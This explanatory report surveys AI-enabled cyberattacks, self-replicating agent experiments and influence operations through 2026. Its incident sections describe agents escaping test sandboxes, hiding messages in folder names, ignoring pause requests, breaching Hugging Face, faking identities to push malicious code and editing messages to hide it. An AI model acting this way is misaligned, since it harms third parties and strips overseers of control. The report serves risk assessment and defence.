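The strongest results come from models whose developers control access, so a criminal might have to wait for an open-weight model to catch up. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated this delay at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June, did about as well on AISI's puzzles as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. On the ranges it only matched Claude Opus 4.5 from the previous November, though AISI considers this comparison weaker because it has far fewer ranges than puzzles.

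The open-weight models were also cheaper. At advertised prices, an attempt of 100 million tokens on The Last Ones cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro was the weakest of the four, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one Opus attempt. Its safeguards were not much of an obstacle, since it refused puzzles only occasionally and AISI got past the refusals just by asking again.

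For a while it was doubtful whether open-weight models would match the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. In tests by NIST, the US standards agency, the open-weight Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. In a test of exploiting software flaws, Kimi K3 failed on all 41 samples, while the leading models succeeded on an average of 20.

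Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, has largely closed that gap. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares the two models on three new ranges with stronger security. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its parameters in November, about five months after Anthropic released Mythos 5. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range.

If the delay stays at four to seven months, then sometime between March and June 2027 anyone will be able to download a model as good at hacking as GPT-6.2 Astra. Benjamin Todd projects that AI research will be nearly fully automated by the end of that year at the earliest, and OpenAI's target is later. On these dates, criminals would have this hacking ability before any company had fully automated its research, even though they get access later. Some attackers already use weaker models. *UK cyber agency seeing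 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) linked a recent rise in AI-assisted attacks partly to "cheap, capable open models".

### Agents that copy themselves

An attack that depends on a model stops once someone takes the model offline. An agent that could install copies of itself on other people's machines would be much harder to stop, because defenders would have to find every copy.

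In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent could break into a second computer, copy a model's parameters and the software that runs it onto that computer, and start a working copy. Each target had one easily exploited flaw of a common kind and no further defences. The researchers counted an attempt as successful if the new copy answered a question.

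| Model | Successes when it tried | Successes counting refusals as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B (open-weight) | 9 of 47 (19%) | 9 of 124 (7%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 (27%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 (15%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 (72%) |

The GPT and Claude models installed a copy of the larger Qwen model rather than themselves, because OpenAI and Anthropic keep their models' parameters private. Their scores therefore measure how well they can hack and set up a server. Claude Opus 4, released nine months before Opus 4.6, succeeded only 6% of the time. The refusals offer little protection in open-weight models, because anyone can remove them with further training.

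In one demonstration, the smaller Qwen model was given a single instruction on a machine in Canada. It broke into a machine in the United States and installed a copy of itself there. That copy did the same to a machine in Finland, and the copy in Finland did the same to one in India. Each machine had a different flaw. The chain took 2 hours 41 minutes, and no person intervened after the start.

This is a laboratory version of a worm that carries its own AI model, with the important exception that the researchers named each target in advance. An AI worm that Cohen and colleagues built in 2024 only passed a malicious prompt from one AI application to another and never moved the model itself.

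A worm keeps spreading if each copy produces, on average, more than one new copy before someone removes it. If each copy finds n suitable targets and succeeds against each with probability p, the condition is

n × p > 1

At the smaller Qwen model's 33% success rate, each copy would have to find more than three suitable machines. The larger model's success rate fell to 9% and then 6% when its copies attacked new targets, and at 6% each copy would need about 17 machines.

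Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck is probably finding vulnerable machines, though they didn't test this. A target needs a powerful graphics processor and room for a large file, and few servers on the open internet have both. Real servers also tend to have defences that the test machines lacked, and the necessary login details are rarely stored where an intruder can find them. Speed would be less of a problem, because each copy took only 30 to 60 minutes to make, while the median company takes ten days to detect an intrusion, according to a figure the paper cites.

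### Operations that last for months

Security researchers use the term "highly autonomous cyber-capable agent" for an AI system that could attack well-defended networks for weeks or months without continuous human oversight, at the level of a sophisticated criminal group or perhaps an intelligence agency. This is close to fully autonomous misuse. Such an agent would need five abilities, and existing tests cover some of them much better than others.

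| What the agent must do | Closest result so far |
|---|---|
| Set up and run its own computers | Qwen models installed working copies on machines they had broken into |
| Coordinate many copies | Each copy passed on its instructions, but the copies didn't work together |
| Obtain money and computing power | Agents took over machines that researchers had prepared, and none had to raise money |
| Avoid detection and shutdown | No security team tried to stop the agents |
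| Adapt and improve | GPT-6.2 Astra devised experiments and built its own tools |

The gaps are mostly in abilities needed only for misuse, such as avoiding detection. An agent might be excellent at finding a way into a network and still alert the network's owners within an hour. AISI plans to add active defences to its ranges, which should show how much of the recent progress depended on their absence.

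A rough calculation suggests that the length of such operations might stop being an obstacle between February and July 2028. Three months of one expert's work is about 500 hours, a little over four doublings from METR's 27 hours. Those doublings would take about 15 months at METR's latest pace and 20 months at AISI's 4.7-month pace for cyber tasks. The real date could easily be later, because the calculation starts from a figure for software tasks, assumes a 50% success rate and leaves out defenders. But OpenAI wants its automated researcher by March 2028, so for the most demanding attacks, the estimate fits the claim that misuse and automated research will become possible at about the same time.

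### Whether AI could sustain itself before it automates research

People disagree about whether AI will be able to keep copies of itself running indefinitely before it can automate AI research. Replication might come first because it doesn't require judgment about which research to pursue, and small models have already performed the main technical steps. The smaller Qwen model fits on a single A100, a data-centre chip that rents for $1 to $2 an hour, and Air and colleagues expect it to run on consumer hardware too.

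The main objection is that the models best able to outwit defenders may need specialised equipment that few machines on the internet have, and their developers guard the parameters. A small model can run on more machines but may not be clever enough to evade the defenders. Agents could get around the shortage of suitable targets by renting computers legally, but at $1 to $2 an hour each, a thousand copies of even the small model would cost roughly $0.7 million to $1.5 million a month. The agents would have to earn or steal that money and get it past a bank's checks.

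Air and colleagues accept that these barriers exist but doubt they will last. Small models are improving quickly, and a capable system could train a smaller one to imitate it. An agent can also use a hijacked machine's computing power for free until the owner notices. These factors all make replication easier, but they don't show that it will come before automated research, which is also advancing quickly.

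Like Anthropic, OpenAI has downgraded replication in its policy, moving it to a research category that doesn't hold up releases. These decisions don't settle which capability will arrive first. Both companies made them before the experiment by Air and colleagues, and a company could reasonably make them because it considers automated research more dangerous, whichever it expects first.

The dispute may matter less for misuse than it seems, because a human attacker can supply whatever the agents lack. The attacker can rent the first machines, list targets, and restart the worm when defenders stop it.

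## What real attacks and accidents with AI agents show

Real attacks are better evidence than simulated ones of how agents cope with opponents, because real networks have staff who may notice an intruder and no tester has planted a flaw in them for an agent to find. However, outsiders learn much less about what happened in a real attack. The public record becomes detailed in the summer of 2025. By November 2026 it included extortion, espionage and break-ins at infrastructure operators, along with several attacks that agents made during tests without anyone intending them to.

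### Extortion and espionage in 2025

In August 2025 Anthropic disclosed that one criminal had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to steal data from organisations and threaten to publish it. The *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) counts at least 17 victims in about a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. Claude scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weaknesses, helped with the break-ins and sorted the stolen records. It also studied victims' finances to work out how much each could pay, and wrote the ransom notes. Most demands were between $75,000 and $500,000. Even if all 17 victims had paid $500,000, the total would be $8.5 million, less than a thousandth of the $10 billion at which Karnofsky's bands for severe damage begin.

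Anthropic's descriptions of who was in charge don't quite agree. In August it wrote that Claude had made tactical and strategic decisions, such as which data to take. In November it wrote of the same case that people had been "very much in the loop directing operations". The criminal had given Claude a file of preferred methods, with a cover story about authorised security testing. Claude seems to have been following a person's directions, though with a good deal of discretion.

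The November report, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), describes a better-organised operation that the company detected in mid-September. A Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code to target roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and got into a handful of them. The group's software split each attack into small tasks that looked harmless individually and gave them to several copies of Claude. The operators also pretended to work for security firms testing their clients' defences. Anthropic eventually noticed the activity because it went on for so long.

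Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the campaign's tactical work. That figure excludes strategy, which people controlled. They chose the targets and had to approve the move from looking around to breaking in, the use of stolen passwords and the final choice of data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, writing code to exploit it and exploring the network, while the operator spent two to ten minutes, or about 1% to 14% of the total time, reviewing the findings and approving the attack. If the operators had walked away, the campaign would have stalled at the next approval.

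The group could presumably have removed the approvals from its software, but it had a reason to keep them because Claude often exaggerated its results, reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries. Research agents have much the same trouble recognising bad work. Some outsiders thought even the 80% to 90% claim was overstated, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*.

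### More attackers in 2026

By the following year, criminals, students and a lone activist were working in a similar way. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations that the company found on its platform between December 2025 and August 2026. None of the cyberattacks used Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos.

The most extensive attack was a Russian-aligned espionage campaign, which Anthropic links to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group associated with Russian intelligence. The attackers concentrated on Ukrainian and European governments and on makers of military drones. Their agents registered web domains, sent deceptive emails and watched for recipients who were deceived. Other agents checked whether security products had detected the attackers' malware and, if so, rewrote it until it was no longer detected. The attackers exported mail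 from at least eight organisations and took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency.

CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (2026) says that the campaign "hit" more than 20 organisations. Anthropic makes a weaker claim, because its count includes organisations that appeared only in the attackers' plans or early scans. Anthropic also places the campaign in the middle of its range of autonomy. A person chose each target and directed the work inside victims' networks, but scheduled jobs renewed stolen logins and copied files from cloud storage without human involvement.

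Affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective known for data theft and extortion, left more to the agents. They set a general goal, such as finding out what a stolen password gave access to, and often didn't understand the victim's systems. One affiliate broke into a software supplier and then copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, belonging to over 40 companies, in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all the work. Other affiliates stole millions of payment card records from a technology provider and reached airline systems that held tens of millions of passenger records.

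A third group, made up of Chinese-speaking operators including two undergraduates, automated the search for new software flaws. Its agents took apart the software in security products, guessed where it might be weak, wrote attack code and tested it on copies of the products in the group's laboratory. One workflow found more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month, and some of the research continued while the operators were away. The group targeted about 50 organisations and took student data from an education company and citizens' records from a Southeast Asian government agency. People usually took part in the break-ins.

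In spring 2026 one French-speaking activist targeted 42 organisations, mainly European political parties, media outlets, think tanks and their software suppliers, and got into at least 14. The activist ran the campaign for a month on stolen API keys, the codes that let software use a paid AI service, so other people paid for the computing. The activist then published a search service on the dark web where anyone could search by name for people connected with the targeted political movement.

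In all these cases, people still chose targets, reviewed results and decided how to profit. Anthropic found that several of the most serious break-ins came from operations in which a person directed every step. More autonomy let attackers reach more victims at lower cost, but it didn't make each break-in worse.

### Evidence from Google, governments and security companies

Anthropic sees only what people do with Claude, so other organisations' reports are a useful check. The strongest claim of autonomy comes from Google. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes a system that Google's threat intelligence group calls exploit_agent. It worked fast and could succeed without help, but it left conspicuous traces. One would expect this if agents learn to break in before they learn to hide, an ability that AI research doesn't train.

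Governments have begun to confirm cases too. In November, Switzerland reported its first five attacks by people using AI agents, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). Four succeeded, two of them against operators of critical infrastructure. The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026) reports that India's cybersecurity agency warned the same month that AI-assisted attackers had triggered unauthorised payments. India's warning is weak evidence of autonomy, because "AI-assisted" covers anything from a well-written email to an agent that carries out the whole attack.

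News outlets reported several more cases in September and October 2026:

- An autonomous agent scanned a Spanish firm for vulnerabilities and then got into its files and data, according to Fadilpašić (2026), in *Autonomous AI agent hit Spanish firm with vulnerability scans before accessing files*.
- The security company TrendAI analysed three campaigns, one of which used 44 agents against targets in Japan, according to The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026).
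- Hackers sent agents against more than 1,200 websites and breached over 100 companies, and some of the break-ins cost only about $50, according to Beinsure's *Cyber hackers use autonomous AI agents to breach over 100 company websites* (2026).

The last of these is close to a real example of the attacker who doesn't mind which attempts succeed. If each company had one website, about one attempt in twelve worked. That rate was enough to breach a hundred companies, but it would be hopeless for someone who needed to get into five particular companies on the same day.

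### The ordinary pattern

Most criminals who use AI use it for less dramatic things. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They classified each user's requests using a standard catalogue of hacking techniques.

Of the 832 users, about 67% had Claude write malicious software, and 84% wanted help avoiding detection. Only 54, or 6.5%, used it for lateral movement, which means moving between machines inside a victim's network. Most therefore used AI to prepare attacks rather than to make decisions during a live one. This is closer to uplift than to autonomous misuse, even though 80% used Claude Code, which could have done more.

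Guru and colleagues gave every user a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the user's apparent threat, the AI's contribution and the actual or possible impact. The share of users with at least a medium score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may account for part of the rise. A high score doesn't mean that anyone suffered harm, because someone who builds dangerous software but never uses it can still score highly.

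The Chinese espionage group got the maximum score of 100. It used 30 techniques, more than the median of 16 but about as many as each of dozens of medium-risk users. It stood out because its software linked the techniques together and let Claude act on the results. Such software is now easier to get, since some of the 2026 attackers downloaded public versions.

The public database *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) lists 289 published reports of attacks since 2023 in which attackers used AI or probably did.

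| Year | Reported attacks | AI carried out some or all of the attack itself |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 27 | 0 |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 (16%) |
| 2026, to November 17 | 177 | 79 (45%) |

Across all years, the database classes 25 attacks as autonomous, 67 as semi-autonomous and 197 as assistance to a person. The 45% for 2026 is far above the 6.5% of banned users who had AI moving through a victim's network. The two figures measure different things, and the study of accounts ended in March. Reporters and security companies also have little reason to write about a criminal who asked a chatbot to tidy up his code, so the database probably exaggerates how common autonomous attacks are. The banned accounts give a better idea of everyday use.

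### Attacks that nobody intended

Agents have also attacked real organisations during safety tests. These incidents are some of the best evidence of what agents can do outside a simulation, although they weren't misuse, because nobody meant to harm those organisations.

The largest incident began inside OpenAI. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that in July 2026 the company was testing several models, with reduced safeguards, on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking problems. Its models had never solved 198 of them. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they could install software through an internal server, which they found ways to misuse.

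By July 8 the agents had turned the server into a message board by hiding messages in folder names. They also exploited flaws in the server to reach the internet, where they looked for solutions to their problems. They reasoned that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might have some. One agent recovered publicly exposed login codes belonging to 14 users, and others combined these with two previously unknown flaws to run their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. By July 12 they had administrator-level control over several groups of servers.

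No person planned or directed any of this. The agents divided up the work, with some looking for flaws and others for passwords, and at one point they waited for another agent's signal before copying data. The copies in the self-replication experiments had passed on instructions but hadn't worked together as these agents did. Still, some agents interfered with one another's work and ignored requests to pause. Most of the agents already had the answers they needed, but mistakenly believed that the grader would also check how they had found them.

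The harm was limited. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agents got into some internal datasets and obtained several service credentials, but the company found no tampering with its public models or software. Its AI-assisted monitoring detected the intrusion, and it used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. Hugging Face didn't know which model was responsible when it announced the attack on July 16. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged on July 21 that its models had carried out the attack.

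OpenAI could have stopped the agents earlier. On June 27, a monitoring tool alerted the company that agents were using an earlier version of the message board, but the staff on call decided the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

Later that month, the UK AI Security Institute had a similar problem. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise in which agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, it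 edited its earlier messages to make them look harmless.

The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no real harm. AISI noticed only because the agent used Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The case is significant even though the agent failed, because deceiving people and covering one's tracks are among the abilities that misuse needs and research doesn't. But AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the developers' safeguards. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the exercise look impossible to solve by permitted means. An OpenAI spokesperson said the conditions "do not reflect ordinary use", according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

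Anthropic has found four more incidents in its own tests, in which a set-up mistake gave agents internet access even though their instructions said they had none. In one, Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for the fictional target of its exercise, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. In another, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and Mythos 5 used a password from one of them to enter a security company's database.

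In that second case, the agent also tried to get money, which no agent had needed to do in earlier tests. Mythos 5 needed an email address to register on PyPI, and a phone number to get the email address. It tried to pay for a number with other people's payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency, but both attempts failed. It then found a free email provider that PyPI hadn't blocked. Getting around this small obstacle is far easier than funding a criminal operation.

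These incidents show that AI agents had this ability by July 2026. They don't show that criminals had it then, because the testers had reduced or removed safeguards and the main model in the OpenAI incident was never meant for release. The agents also used computers that somebody else paid for. Access has since widened somewhat. Anyone has been able to download Kimi K3.1 Pro since November, and it did about as well as Mythos 5 on simulated networks.

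### How far to trust the record

AI developers can monitor their own models but not their competitors', and nobody can monitor a model that a criminal runs on his own machines. The public record therefore covers Claude in detail, partly because Anthropic publishes so much, and says very little about open-weight models. Even Anthropic sees only the part of an attack that goes through Claude. An estimate based on those requests would overstate the AI's share of the work if people did some of it with other tools, and could understate how automated the operation was if the attackers' own software made decisions between requests.

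The known attackers are the ones who got caught, and some were careless. One ShinyHunters affiliate exposed his server's address and several of his passwords. Quieter attackers may be using agents more skilfully without appearing in any report. Anthropic says the cases in its September report "aren't typical misuse", because it chose the most notable and novel ones.

Companies have reasons both to exaggerate and to play down what their models did. A story of an autonomous attack makes a model look powerful, and Anthropic's November report also recommended Claude for cyber defence. But a company is embarrassed when its own tests harm somebody. Anthropic at first described its test incidents as closer to operational failures, and concluded only after further analysis that its models had been reckless and had reasoned in a biased way. Outside confirmation is scarce, and only 57 of the 289 attacks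 in *AI Hacking Incidents* have reports from two or more independent publishers.

"Autonomous" has no shared meaning. Google calls its November case the first fully automated attack, while the database already lists 25 attacks that ran on their own.

Some cases are discovered late or by luck. Anthropic's first search of about 141,000 test transcripts missed an incident from January 2026, which the company found in August while preparing material for METR. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. A victim has far less evidence than the developer. Hugging Face had an excellent record of what the agents did, but it treated them as a criminal's tools and reported the attack to the police. If OpenAI hadn't found the rest of the evidence in its own systems, people might still regard the incident as the most impressive case of autonomous misuse so far.

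### Whether any case was both autonomous and severe

The cases below run roughly from least to most autonomous. Where an attack's date is uncertain, the table gives the month of the report.

| Case | Date | People's role | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion with Claude | Mid-2025 | One criminal directed it | Data theft from at least 17 organisations |
| Chinese espionage | September 2025 | Chose targets, approved major steps | A handful of break-ins |
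| Russian-aligned espionage | To August 2026 | Chose targets, directed break-ins | Mail from at least eight organisations, identity records |
| Chinese-speaking exploit group | To August 2026 | Took part in break-ins, left research running | Theft of student and citizen records |
| Activist against political groups | Spring 2026 | Chose 42 targets | At least 14 break-ins, publication of personal data |
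| ShinyHunters affiliates | To August 2026 | Set general goals, handled extortion | Large thefts of card and customer data |
| Attacks on 1,200 websites | October 2026 | Sent out autonomous agents | Over 100 companies breached |
| Google's exploit_agent case | November 2026 | None during the attack, on Google's account | Successful but noisy intrusion |
| AISI's test | July 2026 | Set a hacking exercise | None found |
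| Anthropic's four test incidents | January to July 2026 | Set hacking exercises | Break-ins, some deleted records |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | July 2026 | Set hacking exercises | Limited data and credentials |

The Spanish, Swiss and Japanese cases probably belong with the more autonomous ones in the lower half of the table, because agents did much of the attacking. It is less clear how much people directed the agents.

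None of these cases was severe. The largest sum in Anthropic's reports is the $1.5 million to $2.5 million that one group sought for a single victim's data. It would take 4,000 payments of $2.5 million to reach $10 billion. Not every victim has published its losses, but an attack as costly as NotPetya would be very hard to miss, even if nobody could tell how much of it AI had done. The record is therefore more reliable evidence that no severe damage occurred than of how autonomously the AI acted.

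Financial losses don't capture all the harm, however. The Russian-aligned group stole drone technology and private messages from people involved in a war, and the consequences are hard to price. But a person made every targeting decision in that campaign, so it isn't a clear case of severe autonomous misuse either.

The Hugging Face incident came closest to combining high autonomy with the potential for severe damage. Many organisations download software and models from the company, and the agents had administrator control of some of its servers, but they were only looking for the answers to a test. People who expect dangerous misuse before AI research is automated can reasonably say that the main thing missing was a malicious instruction. However, Hugging Face noticed the intruders within days, and access to its internal servers didn't necessarily let them alter what its customers download.

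### Karnofsky on past cyberattacks

The lack of severe cases would not surprise Karnofsky. He told 80,000 Hours in July 2025 that there was little precedent for giant harms from cyberattacks, and he found even Russia's cyberattacks on Ukraine "pretty underwhelming". He said that attacks on critical infrastructure had done especially little damage, that operators usually got the systems running again within a few hours, and that physical attacks had done much more damage.

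Whether Karnofsky is right depends on what counts as giant. Ten of the events on Johansmeyer's list, including NotPetya, reached his lower band for severe damage when adjusted for inflation to 2025, but none reached the upper one, and most of the damage estimates are weak. His narrower claim about infrastructure is better supported. The Swiss cases don't contradict it, since breaking into an operator's network is much easier than causing a long blackout.

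Karnofsky also plausibly explains why most of the worst losses happened years ago. Many came from worms, which did much less damage once computers began to install updates automatically. The main exception, NotPetya, came in 2017, after someone leaked powerful exploits that the US National Security Agency had kept secret. If a shortage of good exploits has limited worms since then, AI could end that shortage. The Chinese-speaking group found a dozen possible flaws in a month, which is an early sign of this, though nobody has built a destructive worm from them.

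Past attacks are a poor guide to future damage if the main limit was a shortage of skilled attackers, because agents now supply that skill cheaply. Russia's war on Ukraine is the best evidence that something else also limits damage, since Russia had both skilled hackers and a strong motive.

His other reason for optimism is that defenders have options they don't use because they are inconvenient, such as disconnecting more systems from the internet, demanding more proof of identity and making payments more like those of 1990. The recent attacks support him in one respect. Anthropic found that the attacks relied on familiar weaknesses such as stolen passwords, unpatched equipment and deceptive emails, so defenders already know what to do. In AISI's incident, a single careful maintainer stopped the malicious code.

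But many organisations have neglected these measures for years, and some newer defences fail when people need them. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the intrusion with commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the requests for containing real attack code, so it had to switch to an open-weight model. Some attackers also now go from initial access to full control in about three hours, leaving little time for a person to respond.

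Unused defences help most against a long series of attacks, because each attack gives the next target a reason to accept the inconvenience of using them. They help much less against a worm as fast as WannaCry, because no company can redesign its payment process or disconnect its factories within hours.

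## Influence operations and market manipulation by AI agents

Running an influence operation or a market manipulation scheme is a separate problem from achieving its intended effect. A hacker knows he has succeeded when he gets into the server, but the organiser of an influence operation can post for a year without learning whether anyone changed their mind, and a market manipulator can carry out his plan perfectly and still lose money. Agents can already do much of the work of running these operations, so the timing of dangerous misuse depends partly on whether achieving the effect requires abilities that AI research also needs.

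### Nine influence operations that used Claude

An influence operation has to produce content, maintain accounts that look like real people, coordinate them, and recover when platforms remove them. Then it has to change what people believe or do. Anthropic's September report describes nine operations that used Claude and shows how much of each of these tasks AI had taken over by August 2026. The company rated eight of the operations for reach on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 (content confined to one community on one platform) to 6.

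| Operation | What Claude did | What people did | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian-run radio in the Central African Republic | Wrote scripts, posts and staff contracts | Chose topics and talking points | 4 |
| French advertising agency's fake news sites | Wrote and rewrote articles | Changed the politics to suit the client | 2 |
| Turkish company's platform for Malaysian politics | Built software to run about 1,000 fake accounts | Sold access and set targets | 2 |
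| Russian state media | Drafted articles, captions and scripts | Edited and broadcast them | Not rated |
| Three Iranian state bodies | Wrote campaign plans, manuals and posts | Directed and distributed the campaigns | 3 |
| Fake news for rural Bangladesh | Wrote stories in automatic batches | Built the software and chose the themes | 3 |
| Network linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group | Impersonated an activist in live conversations | Reviewed and approved content | 2 |
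| Political posts in Kenya | Wrote posts in batches of 50 | Supplied topics, arguments and hashtags | 1 |
| UAE campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood | Wrote reports, profiles and UN testimony | Set the aims and paid for a network of accounts | 3 |

Producing content is no longer much of an obstacle. The French agency's roughly 70 invented news sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and sometimes gave the same story opposite slants for different audiences.

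Agents can also pass as people, at least for a while. The Iranian opposition network had Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and then talk to his contacts in his style. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts didn't realise an AI was involved. In a surveillance case, an operator in China who knew no Arabic used Claude to recruit informants in Syria. Claude wrote the messages in the local dialect and translated the replies as they arrived. These cases suggest that the need to deceive people won't hold back misuse for long.

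Coordination was cruder, relying mostly on shared instructions and templates, and there is little evidence that agents consulted one another. In September 2025, the French agency's sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other, an obvious sign that the sites had a common owner.

Human operators usually dealt with problems themselves. The Bangladeshi operator rotated through 29 Claude accounts to avoid limits and detection. The operators of the Malaysian platform reworded their requests when Claude refused them.

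The Bangladeshi operation came closest to running by itself. One program prompted Claude for 15 headlines, three full stories and 15 image descriptions at a time, and another scheduled the finished videos on YouTube at least a month ahead. If the operator had stopped working, videos would have kept appearing for weeks. But like the WannaCry worm, the software repeated a fixed procedure, and it would have kept publishing even if nobody watched the videos.

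Most of the content that Anthropic found drew little or no real engagement. The only operation rated 4 aired its content on an FM station that the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, had founded in 2017. AI made the station's propaganda cheaper to produce, but the station already had listeners.

These ratings may understate what the operations could have achieved, because Anthropic shut some of them down before they could build an audience. Anthropic also can't follow content once it leaves Claude, so it relies on other people's research to learn what happens next. Other developers find similar activity. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts, probably from China, that the company banned.

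### Groups of AI personas that run themselves

A more autonomous operation could be more effective. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue a common aim while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions in real time, need very little human oversight, and can work across platforms.

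None of the nine operations clearly had all five features, but several had some of them. The Iranian opposition network's agent kept long-term memory files, for example, and the Bangladeshi software needed little oversight. Adapting to an audience is the feature with the least evidence. The Malaysian platform counted likes and views, but people decided what to do with the figures. In October 2026, *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, a study of Mali and Ethiopia, still described the full capabilities of swarms as "emerging rather than entrenched".

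Schroeder and colleagues expect swarms to run enormous numbers of small experiments, trying out versions of a message and spreading whichever does best. This should work well for clicks, which are plentiful and immediate. It would work much less well for votes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two messages at the usual 5% significance level, an experimenter needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) / d²

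people per message, where p is the share who vote the desired way and d is the difference between the messages' effects. If p is one half and d is one percentage point, n is about 39,000. The operator would also have to find out how those people voted. An agent that wants to change an election therefore has to use judgement for much of the time, because good evidence is scarce and arrives late. AI research has the same difficulty with choosing which ideas to pursue, so here the two do share a bottleneck.

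But a swarm might be able to influence people without winning any arguments. People often adjust their opinions to what others around them seem to think, so a few thousand apparently unconnected accounts could create a false impression of agreement. Swarms could also harass a journalist or politician until they withdraw from public life, which doesn't require a large audience because the abuse only has to reach one person.

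Schroeder and colleagues call these harms conditional. In their main historical example, Russia's Internet Research Agency used human staff to run a large Twitter campaign in 2016, but 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues reply that AI removes many of the limits on cost and speed that hampered the Russian staff, and that Russia also wanted to spread distrust, which the study of opinions and turnout might have missed. Both points are reasonable, but posting faster and more cheaply doesn't by itself get the content to a wider audience.

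### How persuasive AI is in experiments

AI is very persuasive when someone agrees to talk to it. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on 76,977 British adults in which 19 models argued about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation. The most persuasive model, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, moved opinion by almost 12 points relative to a control group. Conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, and over a third of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later.

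An operator wouldn't need the best model. Training a model with ten times the computing power made it only about 1.6 points more persuasive. Having a second model choose the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies took much less computing power. This method raised a downloadable Llama model with 8 billion parameters from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as an earlier version of GPT-4o. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate, but that would matter little to a propagandist.

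AI is more persuasive than expert humans in written conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several kinds of human persuader in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The strongest humans were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. These debaters chose the issues themselves and had about eight hours of paid preparation, but AI still moved opinion 4.6 points further. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human.

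The advantage seems to come from how much information AI can deliver. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited AI to roughly human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

These results concern what people say they think, but *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI can also get people to act. AI models talked to British adults about real petitions, and a signature counted only if the person went to a separate website and entered a name and email address. The study had 14,779 participants. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

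Across the conditions of each experiment, the effect on opinions did not correlate significantly with the effect on signing. Giving people information was the most effective way to change their minds but the least effective way to get them to sign. Most of the extra signatures came from people who already sympathised with the cause. An influence operation might therefore achieve more by getting sympathisers to act than by converting opponents.

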